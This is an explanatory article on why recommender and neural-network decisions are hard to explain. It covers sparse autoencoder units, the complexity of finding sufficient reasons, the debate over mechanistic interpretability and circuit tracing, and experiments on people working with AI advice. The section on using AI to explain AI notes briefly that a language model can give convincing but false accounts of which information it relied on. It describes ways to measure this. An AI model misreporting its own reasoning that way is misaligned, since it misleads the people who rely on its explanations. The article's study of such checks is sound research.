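Researchers often check a unit's name against the same items that suggested it. Arviv and colleagues had a language model name each unit from the items that activated it most, then counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the named genre. With matrix factorisation, the figure was 100% for horror, comedy and science fiction, but 60% for action and 52% for crime. A high figure shows that the name fits the unit's strongest activations, but not that the unit responds to the rest of the genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues also measured this, and found that their horror unit was active in 89% of cases involving a horror film, but their drama unit was active in only 37% of cases involving a drama.

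The instructions to the language model that names the units can also make them look more meaningful than they are. Alfasi and colleagues told the model to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable broad theme, and no human checked the names.

Kozaczuk and colleagues used a more independent check, based on purchase records from 5,027 American consumers who had also answered a survey about life events. A language model named the units from the purchases, then chose the units relevant to a description such as "new parent". On average across two tests, one on new parents and one on people who had moved house, users with the highest activations on those units were 5.3 times as likely as the average user to have reported the event. The survey answers played no part in the naming, so this is good evidence that the names are meaningful. The result also shows that the method could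 make sensitive traits easier to infer, as the researchers acknowledge.

Simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tests. FastICA, an older technique for separating mixed signals, reached 4.75 times the average rate, and grouping users into clusters reached 4.29 times. On film data, clustering ranked users about as accurately as the autoencoder, though it left more of the relevant users without a score. These results are stronger evidence that embeddings contain nameable concepts than that a sparse autoencoder is needed to find them.

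A second autoencoder trained on the same embeddings may also find different units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". In Klenitskiy and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation with genres varied between training runs, so they averaged five runs when choosing their settings. Kozaczuk and colleagues got more stable results with invented users, recovering 97% to 100% of the 75 interests each time they retrained the autoencoder.

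None of these studies tested named concepts on a live service. The largest data set, used by Spišák and colleagues, covered 571,355 listeners and about 34 million engagements, far fewer than a large platform records in a day. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions an online test of sparse autoencoders in a recommender with around 100 million items, but the purpose was to compress the embeddings.

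Another approach makes the recommender's own embeddings sparse. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura and Alves, 2026) does this with a production-grade version of ELSA. The embeddings could be made ten times smaller without losing accuracy, or a hundred times smaller with a 2.5% loss, and their active coordinates sorted items into groups that people could interpret. Since the recommender uses these embeddings directly, there is no reconstructed copy that leaves part of the original unexplained.

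### From a named unit back to one person's actions

Suppose a user sees a post about tomatoes, and an engineer finds that the model's gardening unit is active for that user. Setting the unit to zero and ranking the posts again would show whether the recommendation depended on it, but not which of the user's past actions activated it.

How hard it is to find out which past actions activated a sparse autoencoder unit depends on the recommender. If a user's embedding is the average of the embeddings of their purchases, then the unit's value before ReLU and TopK is the average of one value per purchase, and the engineer can list those values. With a transformer, the engineer has to delete past actions and see how the unit's activation changes, or use an attribution method to divide the activation among them. Both methods have the same limits here as when they are used to explain recommendation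 scores. Klenitskiy and colleagues display a unit's activation at each film in a user's history. This is a helpful start, but attention mixes information between positions, so the activation at one film can also reflect other films.

Even when an autoencoder finds a direction for an interest such as gardening, the activation may also be a poor measure of how much of that interest a person has. When Kozaczuk and colleagues trained a transformer on their invented histories, the autoencoder found a closely matching direction for 73 of the 75 interests. But its estimates of each user's mixture of interests had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the real mixture, compared with 0.78 for the best linear readout.

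Even an exact list of the actions behind a unit may be long. If sixty small purchases each raise the gardening unit's activation slightly, the word "gardening" is a useful summary of their combined effect. Deleting any one purchase would barely change the activation, and the tomato post would probably keep its place.

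## Why an explanation can exist and still be out of reach

A list of the sixty purchases behind the gardening unit would be an exact explanation, but few people would read it. Whether anyone can explain a recommendation depends on four separate questions:

- Is there a complete causal account of the decision?
- Is there a shorter account that is still accurate?
- Can anyone find it?
- Can a person read and check it?

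A program's full computation is a complete causal account of its output, so a company that keeps the inputs and parameters always has such an account. It may still have no explanation that is more useful. Suppose a recommender uses only yes-or-no features, such as likes, to decide whether to show a post about parking, and an engineer has a full log of the computation.

A recommender's behavior may have no description much shorter than the recommender itself. Suppose a recommender has 20 yes-or-no features and looks up its answer in a table with a row for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, and that someone filled in each row by tossing a coin. Almost no such table has a description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Even an explanation of a single decision would almost always have to name at least 16 of the 20 features before the others could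 no longer change the answer.

A short explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, a recommender with 100 yes-or-no features might show a post to everyone except people with one particular combination of likes. That rule fits in a sentence, but an engineer who can only run the model might have to try every combination to find it, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Access to the model's parameters would help only if the exception were visible in them.

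Finally, the engineer may find an explanation that nobody can use. If the recommender adds up a thousand likes, each with its own weight, a computer can print the weights instantly. The list is exact, but a person would need hours to check the sum and would probably not understand the decision any better.

### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to find explanations for the decisions of several kinds of model that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. One task is to find a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are.

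A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is left out, but it need not be the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a model recommends a match report to anyone who likes the club's page, and to anyone who both follows a player and lives in the city. For a viewer who meets all three conditions, liking the page is a minimal sufficient reason, and so is following a player while living in the city. Liking the page is the smallest because it involves one feature rather than two.

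| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that flip the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a yes when some features are fixed | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

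"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a quick way to prove that it is yes in every case. Problems with the other two labels are probably harder still.

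Linear models are easy to explain because each feature's effect is the same whatever the others are. An engineer can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, then take them from the top until the rest could not reverse it, whatever their values. In tree-based models and neural networks, one feature can change the effect of another, so no such ranking works in general. Even if the engineer knew that the smallest set of likes that guarantees the decision for a user with 200 likes contained ten of them, there would be about 22 quadrillion sets of ten to try, which would take about 700 years at a million per second.

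A minimal reason, meaning one from which no feature can be removed, is easier to find than the smallest possible reason. The engineer starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, putting one back whenever the rest no longer guarantee the decision. This is fast for a decision tree, but for a neural network each step involves a coNP-complete check.

A looser standard makes reasons shorter but not easier to find. Suppose a bank customer would accept a reason that holds for 95% of applicants who share the listed features. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) report in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that even minimal reasons of this kind are hard to find for decision trees, because adding a feature to the list can lower the percentage, so dropping features one by one no longer works. They also proved that linear models don't have this problem if the customer would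 accept a tiny difference in the percentage, such as 94.9997% instead of 95%.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the difficulty can disappear when the explanation covers all users. Knowing more features never lowers the percentage averaged over all users, so the one-by-one method works again. This holds even for a neural network, provided that the engineer averages over a fixed set of data. It can therefore be easier to find out which features a recommender relies on in general than why it showed a particular post to a particular person.

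Models that look simple can also be hard to explain. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied models that add up a separate function of each feature. When features take only a few values, as likes do, the smallest sufficient reason is fast to find. Finding it becomes hard when the features can take any value and the functions are neural networks. They also found that, for likes, exact Shapley values are fast to compute for the model's score but #P-complete to compute for a yes-or-no decision based on that score.

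### What the hardness results leave open

These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that a typical recommendation is hard to explain. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a two-layer network is NP-hard even when its inputs have only two dimensions, yet companies train far larger networks all the time. They settle for parameters that work well, and an engineer could likewise settle for a fairly short reason. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for an analysis less focused on the worst case.

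Experiments on small networks suggest that the search for an explanation can be practical, but that the explanations found are long and offer a limited guarantee. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) computed minimal sufficient reasons for four image classifiers, taking between 9 and 138 seconds on average, depending on the classifier. The reasons contained between 114 and 333 features on average. They guarantee the same decision only for slight changes to the other features, whereas Barceló and colleagues' definition lets those features take any value.

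Faster methods exist, but their answers are often wrong. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested two popular ones, which try random values for the features left out of an explanation instead of proving that the explanation is sufficient. At most 25% of their explanations were sufficient.

A reason that holds for every user in a data set may fail for the next one. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asked how many of an image's 16 blocks a digit classifier needs to keep all its decisions unchanged. It needed 11 for 510 test images, but 15 for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could establish this without trying every input because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches sort the inputs into a manageable number of groups. Nobody has such a list of groups for a large network. Similarly, a Pinterest model that had passed its tests on stored data did worse with live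 users.

### How much a short summary leaves out

The trade-off between a short summary and an exact one depends on how the model's weights are distributed. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1 each. The model outputs yes if the weights of the features a person has add up to at least 1,250. For someone who has every feature, an explanation that guarantees the yes has to list 251 of them. But if the unlisted features are set by fair coin tosses, the heavy feature alone is enough for a yes more than 99.9999% of the time.

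A dense model, by comparison, might take a majority vote of 1,001 equally weighted features. If an explanation lists k of the features that voted yes, and each of the others is set to yes or no at random with equal probability, the decision stays yes with a probability of about Φ(k/√(1001 − k)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Features listed | One heavy feature | Majority vote |
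|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9999% | 51% |
| 9 | over 99.9999% | 61% |
| 40 | over 99.9999% | 90% |
| 71 | over 99.9999% | 99% |
| 251 | 100% | over 99.9999% |
| 501 | 100% | 100% |

Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a classic estimate that people can take in at most about nine items. Nine features are more than enough for the first model, but for the second they do little better than chance.

The majority vote can also be explained briefly by a count: the viewer has, say, 560 of the 1,001 features. Once the weights differ, that count no longer determines the decision, and the exact explanation is the full list of weights. By Barceló and colleagues' measure, this model is still among the easiest to explain, because a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason almost at once. But the measure only covers how hard that reason is to find, and the reason may still include hundreds of features.

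Real likes are correlated, unlike coin tosses. Someone who likes nine football pages probably likes others, so a list of nine likes can preserve a decision far more often than 61% of the time. This overlap makes it hard to tell which likes are responsible for the decision, but it also makes short summaries more accurate.

### The dispute over reverse-engineering networks

Some researchers hope to get past lists of inputs through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts and steps that people can understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that this will probably fail because networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and weak connections between them. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one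 parking space over another.

The main argument is that a readable explanation is too short to capture how an advanced model behaves. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while the explanation might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, such a large model would probably not have been needed. A summary can keep the general patterns, but it loses the unusual cases that much of the model's complexity exists to handle.

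This is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model can be explained briefly, but a weaker reason to doubt that a single decision can be. A decision tree with a million equally deep branches may be impossible to summarise, yet each decision follows from about 20 yes-or-no answers. Only experiments can determine how much of a neural network matters to a given output.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a good reason to expect exact experiments, but little reason to expect short answers, because people designed the training procedure and not the parameters it produced.

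In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that does well on new examples must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that regularities make compression possible. But a compressed file is not generally easier to understand than the original, they note. They therefore treat the claim that people can understand the methods such networks learn as a conjecture, and say that the whole project of mechanistic interpretability depends on it.

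The two sides are closer on the results so far. The AI Frontiers article by Hendrycks and Hiscott describes a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, researchers found a group of neurons involved in one task, but those neurons explained the task less well when its format changed slightly. Potts sees many cases where analysis led to better models, but concedes that it has not yet clearly made AI safer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on today's models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised simple classifiers that detect one thing inside a network, and called for a mix of methods to build confidence that AI systems are safe.

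### What circuit tracing has found

Circuit tracing is a current method for explaining a single output of a language model. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse units similar to those of a sparse autoencoder replace some of the network's layers. They then draw a graph for one prompt that connects the input words, active units and possible next words. Each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to another.

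The graph describes the replacement, which may behave differently from the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, therefore switches off units in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph.

There is good evidence that such graphs contain real information. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers that depart from the documents a model was given, so a graph's shape can help flag bad answers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced harmful advice from an 8-billion-parameter language model to groups of units, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting those groups.

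Other results support the sceptics. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a network that perform one task, in GPT-2, a small, old language model. The task was to work out which person a sentence refers to. One standard method used sentences about two people to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. The circuit's fidelity score, where 1 normally means that it does as well as the whole model, was 0.07 on sentences about two people and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit did not explain even the sentences used to find it, though larger circuits or other methods may do better.

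*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour is often intractable, even approximately, and that this can be true even in shallow networks. It is easier to find a set that reproduces the behaviour but may not be the smallest. If you remove neurons one at a time, the behaviour must break at some point, because the whole network shows it and an empty one doesn't. The neurons left just before the break are enough for the behaviour, and at least one of them is essential to that set, though many of the others may be superfluous.

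### Whether a readable model would do as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. Rudin also argues that people too readily assume a readable model will be less accurate.

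The evidence that interpretable models can rival black boxes is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records, credit histories and medical data. On data from Florida, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use. Rudin also cites image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and perform nearly as well as ordinary networks on some tasks.

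Tests on recommendation data support half of this argument. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They reproduced seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. At Netflix, deep networks had no clear advantage when the only input was viewing histories. Dense logistic regression had the best average rank in De Cnudde and colleagues' comparison on behavioural data.

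But even these simpler models can be unreadable, as when a logistic regression has a million small weights. Simple models also seem to lose some of their advantage when a recommender combines many kinds of signal, since LinkedIn's feed lost accuracy when a weighted sum replaced the nonlinear part of its ranking model. Rudin's advice therefore suits a decision that depends on a dozen meaningful facts better than a feed that depends on thousands of past actions.

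One compromise is to keep the large network but train it so that its explanations can be tested. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and requires the model to have been trained on such changes. Pandey and colleagues followed the same principle when they tested attention weights using a second model trained on histories with gaps.

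### Using AI to explain AI

AI systems can do much of the search for an explanation. Researchers used to interpret circuit-tracing graphs by hand, looking through examples that activated each unit. Arora and colleagues automated the whole process. Their system groups units that play similar roles, a language model describes each group, and a simulator scores the descriptions. The system recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed.

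The description also needs checking, because a language model can write a convincing account of something that did not happen. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) shows how to measure the accuracy of a language model's statement about which pieces of information it relied on. An omission is a piece that influenced the answer but is missing from the statement, and a false attribution is a piece that the statement includes but that did not influence the answer. Both rates matter because a model that always answers "none" makes no false attributions but omits everything that influenced it.

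How far automation narrows the gap depends on whether someone can test the explanation without trusting the system that generated it. A counterfactual is easy to test because running the recommender once more shows whether the decision changes. A claim such as "95% of people with these nine likes would get this post" takes more work to test, but doing so is still practical. About 26,500 random trials are enough to estimate the percentage to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features the model has, according to a standard formula that Subercaseaux and colleagues use.

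Random trials can't establish that a reason is sufficient, meaning that it holds without exception. If it fails for one person in a million, 26,500 trials have less than a 3% chance of finding a failure. A proof could establish it, but if NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some sufficient reasons for neural networks have no short proof. So even an explainer that always found the right answer could not always give people a practical way to confirm it.

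Most users cannot run even the easy tests, because they have no access to the recommender. They have to trust the company, or an auditor with access, to run the tests and report the results honestly.

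## What diffuse causes mean for people who work with these systems

Doctors who consult a diagnostic model, engineers who maintain a ranking model and people who scroll through a feed all have to act on outputs they cannot trace to a few causes. Doctors have to decide whether to accept a single answer, engineers have to judge whether a change has improved millions of outputs, and users have to work out how to get different results.

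### When a person and a model do better together

If a model is right more often than a professional, the professional could just accept all its advice. Involving the professional improves accuracy only if the two do better together than either does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this complementary performance.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study when this happens in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the person never changes an answer on which both agree. The researchers' definitions then imply that the pair beats the model only if

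P(person rightly overrules the model) > P(person wrongly overrules the model)

and beats the person only if

P(person rightly gives way) > P(person wrongly gives way)

For example, a model might be right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 70%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 560, only the model in 240, only the doctor in 140, and neither in 60. A doctor who always knew when to accept the model's answer would be right 940 times. But a doctor who corrects half of the 140 model errors and rejects 30% of the 240 correct answers is right 798 times, compared with 800 for the model alone. The pair's accuracy therefore depends on whether the doctor can tell when the model is wrong. Many researchers expected explanations to help with this.

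### Early experiments with explanations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model if they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and for each version some participants saw the weights while others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions.

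People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their price estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced this apartment too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

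In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout nearly eliminated the difference, so the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. A list of thousands of weights probably would not have helped them.

Bansal and colleagues noticed that when earlier studies reported a benefit from explanations, the model alone had usually done better than the person and model together. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The 1,626 online workers in their studies judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test (the LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence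 reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as influential did not raise their accuracy, which was 88%.

Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks, the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, either. They made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs of a person and a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs did 0.46 better than the person when the person was the better partner, but 0.54 worse than the model when the model was. Whether the model gave an explanation or a confidence level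 made no significant difference.

One experiment in that analysis used the same design for several tasks. People helped by a model did better than people or the model alone at identifying birds, but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were already more accurate than the model at identifying birds, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

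### Experiments with generative AI

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The overall pattern therefore holds for generative models as well as older ones.

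In these experiments, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. They also improved more when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and these pairs came closer to beating the better partner or did beat it. These comparisons are exploratory because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

Some of the clearest recent trials come from medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, written cases to diagnose. One group worked alone, and the other answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestions. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one. The paper also cites a trial by Everett and colleagues of two ways of working with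 an AI system. The table compares these trials with the earlier experiments.

| Task | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 84% |
| Diagnosing kidney cases (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis in Everett and colleagues' trial | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

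In the kidney trial, wrong advice did little harm. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But good advice often didn't help. When the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of 178 cases.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among 101 general physicians who wrote treatment plans. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out valuable recommendations and scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI as they had used it.

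Other experiments found the opposite failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up these suggestions. The first ten were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

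Campagner and colleagues call a related problem the "dominance trap". In some of the clinical cases they analysed, the model was so much more accurate than the doctors that the doctors corrected it less, which prevented the doctors and model together from doing better than the model alone. If models keep improving faster than people learn to find their remaining errors, this problem may become more common.

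### When an explanation helps

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, even though the explanation made them more confident.

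On LSAT questions, explanations did help. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 were right 72.5% of the time. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors with explanations and 27.5% without them. Each group had only 20 people, and no group worked unaided, so the experiment doesn't fully establish complementary performance.

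The difference probably arises because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Persuasive wording alone does not make an explanation easier to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, without making decisions more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

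### How engineers work with entangled signals

Engineers face a different difficulty because they keep changing the model. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* calls this difficulty entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When the values of one input change, the weights on all the others may change too, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect.

Suppose a recommender estimates someone's interest in football from a like and a follow. Each signal equals the interest plus independent noise, and the interest and both noises have variance 1. A redesign then moves the like button to where people often hit it by accident, which raises the variance of the noise in likes to 4.

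| | Weight on the like | Weight on the follow | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After it, with the old weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After retraining | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Retraining raises the weight on follows by a third, although nothing about follows has changed. An engineer who traced one prediction before and after retraining might conclude that follows had become more informative. Monitoring the average error would reveal the problem sooner, because the error doubles as soon as the button moves.

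Teams use controlled experiments, also called A/B tests, to find out whether a change is an improvement. The system randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and engineers compare the averages. As in the experiment on X's political effects, they do not have to trace individual recommendations. Pinterest's engineers learned from such a test that they had removed too many features, which they had not discovered from stored data.

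These experiments can measure effects far too small to see in individual cases. Engineers would need about 3.8 million people in each group to detect a rise in the reply rate from 4% to 4.04%, by the usual statistical standard and with one post per person. A large platform has enough users for this. But engineers who look only at the average effect can miss harm to a small group, and they won't know what to repair.

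Tracing is more useful for repairs. In *Looking inside machine learning black boxes*, Evans describes working with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When colleagues asked why a model had made a choice, often nobody knew exactly. The team tested models thoroughly before release, and the results generally held up, but Evans worried about what would happen if the incoming data changed.

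A colleague then built a tool that listed the condition each tree had applied to a case and the probability it had assigned. Evans could often see at once that a choice made sense, or that the training data probably contained a mistake. In an invented example about flights, a tree gives a 98% chance of delay to any flight after 7am with fewer than 30 passengers, which is implausible enough to make an engineer check the data. The tool worked because people could read each condition, whereas a transformer that processes a thousand past posts has no readable conditions to list.

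### What users can change

Some feed controls are fixed rules. X removes posts from blocked or muted accounts before its ranking model scores anything, so blocking an account works whatever the model has learned. The effect of tapping "not interested" is less predictable if it works by changing the model's later predictions.

In the earlier example, the parking post scored 0.105 under X's August weights, with a predicted 0.3% chance that the viewer would tap "not interested." Suppose the viewer does tap it. If the model then predicts a 0.6% chance for the next parking post, that post's score falls to −0.024. If the prediction rises only to 0.33%, the score falls to 0.092 and the post may keep its place. The published weight is the same in both cases, so the effect of the tap depends on how much the model learns from it.

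X could measure this by running the recommender on the same history with and without the tap. It would also have to check whether the effect lasts. With Facebook Likes, hiding whole groups of related pages worked for longer than hiding a few individual pages.

With a control over a concept such as "gardening", someone whose gardening unit reflects sixty small purchases could turn down one setting instead of deleting sixty records. The setting would have to stay in force, because new purchases would otherwise raise the unit's activation again.

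Spišák and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that people benefit from some control over recommendations, for example by accepting more of them. In one study, users set the weights of different recommendation methods. In others, they chose how closely music should match their taste, or adjusted qualities such as danceability. Those controls worked on recommendations the system had already produced. Changing a concept inside the model can also affect which items it finds, but this helps only if the unit named for that concept steers the recommendations, and not all units do.

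An editable written profile would be easier to understand than a panel of units. Wang and colleagues built a recommender that uses written reasons as an input, so a user could in principle correct them. But the recommender also uses the user's history, so it might make the same recommendation after the correction. A company that offers an editable profile should therefore test whether editing it changes the recommendations.

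### Whether to rely on what nobody can trace

One position is that people should not rely on a system they cannot trace, because they won't know when it will fail. The Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where a team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely go home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate model with readable rules, trained on the same records, recommended sending home patients who also had asthma.

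Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did so well that they seemed from the records to be at low risk. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The readable rule exposed it, but tests on further records from the hospital would not have, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

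The opposing view is that good test results can justify relying on a system. Nautilus quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who argued that researchers with enormous data sets could "place faith in empirical success", since their models can use more features than a person could consciously consider. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that human decisions are not transparent either, and that people may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it. There is also a precedent in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works.

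The comparison with medicines supports relying on systems that people have tested in use. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give patients the drug. The pneumonia records did not show what would happen if the hospital sent asthma patients home, so accuracy on those records was much weaker evidence. Testing a system in use can provide stronger evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations and rose more often.

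Even a good trial gives little information about very rare errors. If a system makes no serious error in 3,000 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error. Testing therefore works best for tasks such as choosing a film and much of feed ranking, where cases are frequent, errors are small and reversible, and results appear quickly.

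Tracing matters more when errors are rare but severe, when conditions differ from those in the tests, or when the reason for a decision determines whether it is acceptable. For example, a hiring model may predict performance accurately and still break the law by relying on race. A feed can also pass every test its owner runs and still serve its users badly, because the owner chooses what to measure. X's engagement measures would not have revealed the change in political opinions that independent researchers found.

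Requiring traceable decisions can reduce profits or accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhang in which limiting a firm to interpretable policies reduced its profits by 7.5%, or 23 cents per customer. Some organisations still accept such losses. Nautilus reports that an insurance company chose a less accurate model with understandable rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

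### What can take the place of a full trace

A confidence level is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among posts with a 4% predicted chance of a reply, for example, about 4% should get one. A company can check this by counting replies, without explaining any prediction. The confidence also has to separate likely errors from likely successes, since a model that predicted the average rate for every post would also be calibrated. It did so in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, where the model was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews it was less confident about and 1 of the 25 it was more confident about.

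People don't always make good use of such numbers. On the LSAT questions, people were right 47.0% of the time when shown probabilities, about the same as when shown only the AI's answer. On the visual puzzles, people who made every decision themselves were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice was far ahead of its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They worked out this rule from the same answers, so it still needs a separate test.

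Another substitute is an output that people can check without knowing how the model produced it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a system that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw CORA's answers and judged whether the citations supported them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but wrong answers also became more convincing when the citations seemed to support them.

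| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted CORA's correct answer | 77% of 121 cases | 34% of 50 cases |
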